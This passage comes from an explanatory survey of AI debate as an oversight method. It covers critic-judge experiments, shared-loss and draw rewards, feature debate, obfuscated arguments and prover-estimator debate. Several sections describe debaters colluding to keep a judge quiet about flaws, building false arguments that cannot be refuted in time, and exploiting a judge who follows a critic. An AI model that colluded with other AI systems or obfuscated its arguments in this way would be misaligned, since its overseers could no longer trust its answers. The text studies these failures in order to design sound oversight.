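Rebuttals after the critic's first statement rarely changed the verdict. In the first three rows, verdicts with and without them matched 94–99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to untrained models, since training might teach debaters to use rebuttals better.

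### When the critic did not help

For the two pairings that failed on code, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own when they had a critic. In a review of transcripts that ended in a correct verdict, gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

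Elasky and colleagues describe a case in which such a judge, gpt-oss-20B, confidently dismissed a correct objection. The critic had said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program treated n = 0 as a special case, but the program contained no such special case.

Debate also helped less when the judge was already good. With Qwen3.5-122B as both judge and debater, the gain over the adviser on code fell from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 3.3, because this judge did much better without a critic than the smaller one had. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions also cut its gain, to 7.3. The original instruction to distrust the proposer's defense had led it to reject too many correct programs when no critic was present, so 7.3 is the safer estimate for that pairing. The critic's advantage over the judge is an explanation that fits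 these results, but it rests on a handful of pairings, each from a single family of models.

A reader who had worked on earlier debate studies questioned the use of macro-F1 because it favors a judge who gives both verdicts about equally often. If half the answers are correct, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 when approving half the answers and about 0.40 when approving 90% of them, though the verdicts are equally uninformative. Debate might therefore look better than an adviser just by making the judge approve fewer answers.

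Elasky and colleagues accepted that their paper had overlooked this, and measured its effect. In the large Qwen pairing on code, the judge approved 79.0% of answers after a debate and 86.4% after hearing the adviser. Random verdicts at those rates would differ by about one point of macro-F1, far less than the 14 points they had measured. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers approved plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. Random verdicts score 0 on it at any approval rate, and debate was still significantly better in the same five rows. The reply answers the objection, but debate's gain on code was only 7.6 points in plain accuracy, about half its gain in macro-F1.

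### Who decides that both are wrong?

The same reader thought the format looked less like adversarial debate than like a grader with extra scaffolding. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial, but said their reward might still make it work as a game. They did not say who would determine that both debaters were wrong. An answer key could show this, but a developer who had one could reward correct answers directly. Without a key, the judge would have to decide, and in their experiments the judge gives a verdict on the answer even if the critic has agreed with it.

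A judge who relies on the critic is unlikely to do this well. The large Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 on code when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. If so, when the critic wrongly agrees, the judge will usually agree too, and the shared loss will seldom fall on the debaters who deserve it.

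Elasky and Nakasako's earlier two-answer debates give a rough idea of the consequences. Their judge caught a shared error only 11% of the time after a debate. If b is 0.11, disputing a wrong answer is worthwhile only if the objection would succeed more than 44.5% of the time. When the debaters did not respond to each other, the judge caught a shared error 62% of the time. If b is 0.62, the threshold falls to 19%.

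A developer could compensate with a larger shared loss, but honest critics would sometimes incur it too. Suppose the shared loss is 5 and the judge wrongly rejects one in ten of the correct answers that the critic endorses. The critic then loses 0.5 on average when it agrees honestly, so it does better by objecting falsely if the objection has more than a 25% chance of succeeding.

Alternatively, the judge could assess agreed answers without seeing the critic's endorsement. In those two-answer debates on code, the judge approved 90% of wrong programs after reading the debate but 30% when it saw only the programs. However, the proposer would then train against an unaided judge whenever the critic agreed, and Google DeepMind's proposer learned to exploit an unaided judge.

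### Draws in training

Nobody had trained a model with this reward when Elasky and colleagues described it in 2026. They said they wanted to try both this reward and a zero-sum version, but warned that doing so might be expensive. No results from such training appear to have come out as of October 2026.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing this when they allowed draws in preliminary runs, which did no better than training with the judge alone. The appendices describe two other failed techniques in detail but give no figures for the draws, and do not explain what reward a draw earned or who could declare one.

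Draws could remove the proposer's incentive to prefer the truth. Suppose the critic can accept a draw that gives each side 0.5. It will do so whenever it expects to win less than half of the judge's votes. If it could win 40% of the votes against the falsehood F and 30% against the true answer T, it takes the draw in both cases, and the proposer earns 0.5 for either answer. Without draws, the proposer would have earned 0.7 for T and 0.6 for F, a small reason to prefer the truth. Elasky and colleagues' shared loss would restore a difference between the rewards for T and F, but only if the judge could still tell that the critic had let a wrong answer pass.

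### Paying both sides to keep quiet

Kovařík's 2020 example of the flaw that is hard to explain shows how a shared loss can reward silence. To put numbers on it, suppose a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and each side would otherwise win half the time. Mentioning the flaw confuses the judge 10% of the time and otherwise raises the debater's chance of winning to 55%. Its expected reward depends on what happens after confusion:

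- If confusion leads to a draw, the debater expects 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = +0.09.
- If confusion makes both sides lose, it expects 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01.

Keeping quiet earns 0. In the second case the opponent prefers silence too, since it expects −0.19 if the flaw comes up. A small change in the numbers would change the debater's choice. If 55% were its overall chance of winning, including the risk of confusion, the debater would expect +0.10 even under the shared loss and would speak up.

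Elasky and colleagues' scheme applies the shared loss to agreement rather than to confusing arguments, so it discourages the critic from staying silent while it is still choosing a side. At that stage, agreeing can never leave both debaters better off than a dispute would, because their rewards add up to zero in a dispute and to zero or less in an agreement. A critic may still keep quiet about a flaw it cannot explain well, but this leaves the proposer worse off, because the proposer would have won most of those disputes.

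Once the critic has agreed, both debaters want the judge to give their shared answer a high probability. Suppose each debater loses 1 − p, where p is the probability the judge assigns to the answer that debater supports. If both support F and the judge rates it 0.6, each earns −0.4. If the critic notices a fatal flaw and explains it, the rating drops to 0.1 and each earns −0.9. Both do better if the critic says nothing, and better still if they work together to raise the rating to 0.9. Kovařík warned about this situation, and the debaters could easily lead a judge who already tends to follow the critic.

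Opposite rewards do not completely rule out collusion either. A participant in the 2020 discussion pointed out that two AIs with opposed goals can still cooperate if they expect different outcomes. For example, both might welcome a confusing argument because each thinks the confused judge will take its side. Kovařík accepted this but thought that debaters that were copies of one model would rarely have such different expectations.

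A developer could let the critic withdraw its agreement during the debate. In the example, a critic that withdrew after finding the flaw would be disputing an answer rated 0.1, and would earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 instead of −0.4. But this would also allow the last-minute attacks that the critic learned in Wells and colleagues' runs.

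## False arguments that cannot be refuted in time

A false answer can keep a high probability even when the judge reasons well and the opponent is honest and capable, because the debate ends before anyone can show what is wrong with the answer. Some other false answers keep a high probability because the judge makes mistakes, as when critics in the 2026 training runs won with unfounded objections.

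### A judge who hears only a few facts

Kovařík and Carey study this with a simple model, which they call feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them, such as the probability that a medicine works. The debaters state their answers, a1 and a2, then take turns revealing one fact at a time until each has had N turns. They don't misstate facts, because the judge could check and penalize a lie. The judge updates on each fact and ends with an estimate m. Debater 1's reward is

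|m − a2| − |m − a1|,

and debater 2 receives the negative of that. If the answers are 0.9 and 0.2 and the judge ends at 0.7, debater 1 receives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Each debater therefore wants its answer to be close to the judge's final estimate, whether or not that estimate is right.

If the correct answer depends on at most N facts, either debater can reveal all of them without help, so the judge ends at the correct answer whatever the other debater does. If it depends on even one more fact, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows.

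A short debate can mislead the judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge must weigh independent pieces of evidence about whether a medicine works. The judge can add up their strengths as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), starting from 0, which means 50%. Ten modest studies each add 0.5, and three striking failures each subtract 1. All the evidence together gives 5 − 3 = 2, or a probability of 88%. In a debate, each side presents its strongest evidence first.

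| Turns for each debater | Log-odds at the end | Judge's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 | 18% |
| 6 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 88% |

With three turns each, both debaters answer 18% in the only equilibrium, although every statement in the debate is true and the judge adds them up correctly. The judge in the model ignores the fact that the debaters chose which facts to present. A judge who considered what they had no time to mention might do better.

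A dishonest debater can also use up an honest debater's time. Kovařík and Carey describe objections that take one turn to raise and several to answer. If the honest debater has ten turns and needs four to make its case, answering two objections that take four turns each leaves only two turns for that case.

They suggest that developers check a debate by swapping the order of speaking. If the judge would end at 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other, the debate's worst-case error is at least 0.2, half the difference. But a debate can pass this check and still be badly wrong. In the medicine example, the order makes no difference, yet the judge is off by 70 percentage points.

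Debate does better in this model when some facts matter much less than others. Suppose each argument reveals one binary digit of a fact, and each fact matters at most half as much as the one before. After each debater has taken N turns, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With 16 turns each, the error is at most a sixteenth of L.

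The debaters in this model can only reveal facts, but those in the 2018 proposal can also make broad claims. Kovařík and Carey think these claims are probably critical to the success of debate. Broad claims help only if the opponent can find any errors in them.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In the earlier example about the primes below a million, Bob could say which half of Alice's count was wrong because he could count the primes himself. In 2020, after more experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that a dishonest debater can often avoid this kind of exposure. It builds an argument with three properties:

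- A small number of wrong steps make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is too long for anyone to find those steps by checking at random.
- Neither debater knows where they are, even if both know that the conclusion is false.

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a debater makes a false argument that the honest debater cannot refute in time. One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Known tests quickly show that the number isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. A debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and say that each range contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but cannot say which, because doing so reliably would mean factoring the number.

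Suppose an argument has a hundred such steps, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that the whole argument holds depends on how the possible errors are related.

| Relation between the errors | Probability that all 100 steps are true |
|---|---|
| Independent | 37% |
| Exactly one step is wrong | 0% |
| All steps are true or all are wrong | 99% |

The judge sees the same 99% for each step in all three cases. If exactly one step is wrong and the judge decides the debate by checking a single step, the debater arguing for the false conclusion wins 99 times out of 100. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, that debater earns 0.98 on average. The judge would have to check 50 steps to have an even chance of finding the error.

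The judge cannot solve this by distrusting long arguments, because some honest arguments are just as long. A dishonest debater can claim that a long honest argument contains an error somewhere, and the honest debater cannot show otherwise in the time available. If an argument depends on a hundred independent steps, the judge must be about 99.9% confident in each step to be 90% confident in the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano outlined honest arguments about physics questions and found that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest side. They thought this was probably too much to expect.

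A judge might not be fooled by the RSA-2048 example, because finding a factor is obviously harder than following the proof that a primality test works. Ordinary arguments offer fewer such clues. Barnes and Christiano believed they could use a general recipe to construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then does the same for further claims. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has several plausible but false premises, without needing to know which ones are false.

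An honest expert may be unable to refute a false argument. Experts often know an answer through concepts and experience that they cannot turn into steps a layperson can check. If someone else breaks the question into such steps, the expert may not know which one is wrong.

### Scoring the debaters' own probabilities

Honest debaters in these arguments have to admit some uncertainty, and a reward for winning puts them at a disadvantage for doing so. Suppose a step has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever figure was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

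Barnes and Christiano replaced this with a score for the amount of evidence in favor of one debater over the other. One such score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains ln(0.9999/0.98) = 0.02 when the step is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001) = 5.3 when it is false. It loses about 0.09 on average, so exaggeration no longer helps it.

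This fixes the incentive, but learning is still slow. If one step in a hundred is false, 99 checks out of 100 still slightly favor the dishonest debater, who takes the large loss only when somebody checks the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, when debaters have limited ability, a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough to check at random or that remain valid unless they contain many errors. In complexity terms, debate with efficient debaters would reach only the class MA, in which a judge checks a written proof using some random choices. The 2018 PSPACE result, by contrast, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

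### What a judge may infer from silence

Judges usually can't check a whole argument, so they have to decide what to conclude when nobody challenges a claim. Christiano proposed a rule for this to Demski in July 2020. If no time is left, the judge makes a best guess. If there is time for N + 1 more steps and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of N steps.

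Christiano accepted that this assumption would be false early in training. Even at the end, silence would show only that neither debater expected to win a challenge by much. He called the question of what this implies about the truth "basically the open research question" and hoped that judges could draw stronger conclusions as N grew.

Demski worried that debaters could defend a claim without reaching something the judge could check. They might argue in a circle too long to complete before the debate ended, or add new justifications until time ran out. A debater who knew when the debate would end could also save its worst claim for the last step, when nobody could reply. He proposed ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every step, so that all statements would face the same expected amount of scrutiny.

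Christiano replied that a judge with no time left should not accept "X because Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the inference from them to X are all self-evident. Doubts about Y and Z would carry over to X, so a circular argument would leave the judge uncertain. For the same reason, the judge should mostly ignore a claim if the debaters could defend the opposite equally well in the time available.

This answers the worry about circular arguments. Obfuscated arguments are harder to handle, because what the judge can infer from the opponent's silence depends on whether the opponent could have found the error. Suppose the judge starts at 50% on a claim, and the opponent never challenges true claims.

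| Chance that the opponent would expose a false claim in time | Judge's probability after no challenge |
|---|---|
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 1% | 50% |

Silence is good evidence in the first row and almost no evidence in the last. In that last case, a judge who follows Christiano's advice would ignore the claim, which stops the obfuscated argument but also rejects long honest arguments. The judge also has to know which row applies, and the debaters may be unable to prove that they would have found any error.

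### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each step is to be wrong. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras released the first version in 2025. Three later co-authors found an error in its main theorem and corrected it in the July 2026 version, which this account follows.

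One debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks the answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities. The debate has d levels, and k counts them down from d to 1. The number r is less than 1, so payments grow towards the end of the debate.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability p that the correct answer is yes.
2. The computer draws "yes" with probability p. The prover receives r^(d+1) if the draw matches its answer, and 0 otherwise.
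3. The prover says whether p is too low (s = +1), about right (s = 0) or too high (s = −1). It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. The computer draws one combination using those probabilities. C is 1 if the original claim would be true under that combination and 0 if it would be false. The prover receives r^k × s × (C − p).
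6. The prover picks a subclaim. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new p, and steps 3 to 6 repeat one level down.
7. At the bottom, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true (J = 1) or false (J = 0). The prover receives s × (J − p).

The estimator receives the negative of each of the prover's rewards, so the game is zero-sum. Step 5 rewards the prover for pointing out that the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its old one. The judge's own opinion enters only in step 7.

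### One round with numbers

Suppose the prover correctly says that a medicine works. The prover has three sound lines of evidence, any two of which would be enough. The debate has one level and r is 0.5, so an honest estimator gives the prover a reward of 0.25 in step 2 and nothing afterwards.

The estimator could reduce the first payment by claiming to doubt the answer. If it says 0.6 instead of 1, step 2 pays only 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 on average. The prover then says that 0.6 is too low and presents its three subclaims. The estimator can now do one of two things:

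- **Tell the truth about the subclaims.** It says that all three are certainly true. The medicine would then certainly work, which contradicts the earlier 0.6, and the prover gains 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20.
- **Stay consistent.** It says there is a 40% chance that two of the three are false, with each pair equally likely. This agrees with 0.6, so step 5 pays nothing on average. But each subclaim now has a probability of only 0.73. The prover picks one and says that 0.73 is too low, the judge finds it true, and the prover gains 0.27.

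| Estimator's behavior | Step 2 | Step 5 | Step 7 | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Doubts the answer, then honest | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Doubts the answer and the evidence | 0.15 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The estimator loses least when it is honest. Payments grow with each level because the judge checks last, and an honest prover must be able to recover all its earlier losses at that check.

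### Why hiding a flaw stops paying

Suppose the prover defends a false answer with an argument of a hundred steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator knows that the answer is false and gives it a probability of 0, so step 2 of the protocol gives no reward. It then assigns a probability of 1/100 to each of the hundred cases in which exactly one step of the argument is wrong. The answer is false in all of these cases, which agrees with the probability of 0, so step 5 of the protocol gives no reward either.

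Each step now has a probability of 0.99. The prover picks one and says that 0.99 is too low. It gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average gain is zero. Under a rule that gave +1 for winning the last dispute and −1 for losing it, the prover gained an average of 0.98 with the same argument.

Obfuscation fails here because the prover must show in which direction the estimator is wrong. If the estimator doesn't know where the error is, saying so is the right estimate, and it loses nothing by doing so. A prover that secretly knew the location could avoid the bad step and gain 0.01 for certain. The estimator would then need to know enough to lower the probability it assigns to that step. In the proof, it gets this knowledge by consulting the prover's strategy.

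### The stability assumption and the theorem

An honest prover also needs protection, because an estimator could claim that a sound argument contains a hidden flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues protect only stable arguments. Suppose the estimator's probability of being wrong about each subclaim is at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the probability of being wrong about the whole claim is then at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

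In one of their examples, the claim is that a majority of the studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. With 120 studies, 80 are favorable, and 20 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. An estimator that predicts 20 wrong studies without identifying them has to give each favorable study a 25% chance of being wrong. The probability that the majority disappears can therefore be four times the probability that each favorable study is wrong, so ρ is 4. The medicine example has a ρ of 1.5, and the value of 2 used above is safe for it.

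The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator.
- **Soundness.** For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is as small as one likes.

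With ρ = 2 and one level, a prover that always tells the truth earns at least 0.25. A prover that is right 70% of the time earns at most 0.175 plus η against a good estimator. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a false argument fails even if the prover deliberately made it unstable. The theorem allows the completeness condition to fail on a small share of questions.

A second theorem covers a game where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds as well as it can. Under similar conditions, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly in every equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend several training updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. They also point out that a developer can use the prover's average reward to check whether training has worked, which is impossible with p1 − p2 in self-play. But this check is reliable only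 if the estimator is good, because a poor estimator could reward a dishonest prover just as much.

The protocol can also give a stronger training signal than picking steps at random. If each claim splits into ten parts and there are three levels, a random search needs about 1,000 debates to find one hidden flaw. The theorem replaces the ten with ρ, so if ρ is 2, a useful signal appears after on the order of eight debates.

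### Claims the assumption excludes

A proof with 100 steps, all necessary, has a ρ of 100. Suppose such a proof is correct, but the developer has set ρ to 2. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong, just as it did with the false argument. The prover earns nothing until the last payment, and then only 0.01. The estimator would have lost 0.25 by being honest, so it does better by rejecting the correct proof. If the developer sets ρ to 100 instead, the theorem applies, but the guaranteed reward for a correct answer shrinks to 0.0001.

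The protocol therefore most clearly excludes mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checked proofs in Lean and keep prover–estimator debate for claims supported by many pieces of uncertain evidence. A prover can also look for a more stable argument, and it needs only one. In their software example, the prover offers many tests of its code, which together make it likely that the code is correct even if the estimator doubts each test. The protocol also excludes answers that the prover knows from experience but cannot break into subclaims it can answer.

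Rejecting unstable arguments is safer than accepting them, but it does not distinguish the sound ones from the obfuscated ones, which was the problem Barnes and Christiano posed. In an online discussion of the 2025 version, one critic argued for this reason that the paper should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Another participant thought the paper made significant progress because false answers no longer win, though true answers can still be rejected.

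The estimator's size is another difficulty. It must assign a probability to every combination of subclaims, and for q subclaims the theorem's bound on its size contains the factor q × 2^(3q). That is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so an argument with a hundred steps would have to be spread over many levels. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. The procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers, so nobody could carry it out in practice. The last reward also still depends on the judge, and the paper leaves systematic errors in human judgment to future work.

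### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as prover and estimator on questions about the long passages in QuALITY. Stronger language models stood in for the judge and decided whether the final subclaims were true. Guan and Hou trained the estimator using its squared error on labeled subclaims, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

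Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. With the smallest model, which had about one billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. The prover hardly changed from its starting point. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate after training, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could read the passage.

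Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory do not guarantee that models can learn the intended behavior. That warning is fair, but their evidence does not establish their further claim that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates shallow and the judge's labels noisy. The experiment also did not test the formulas above exactly, because the estimator was trained for accuracy on labeled subclaims instead of receiving the negative of the prover's reward.

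It also did not test obfuscation, since none of the debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou recommend first obtaining reliable labels and coherent subclaims, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would train both sides together and try arguments with hidden flaws only after that.
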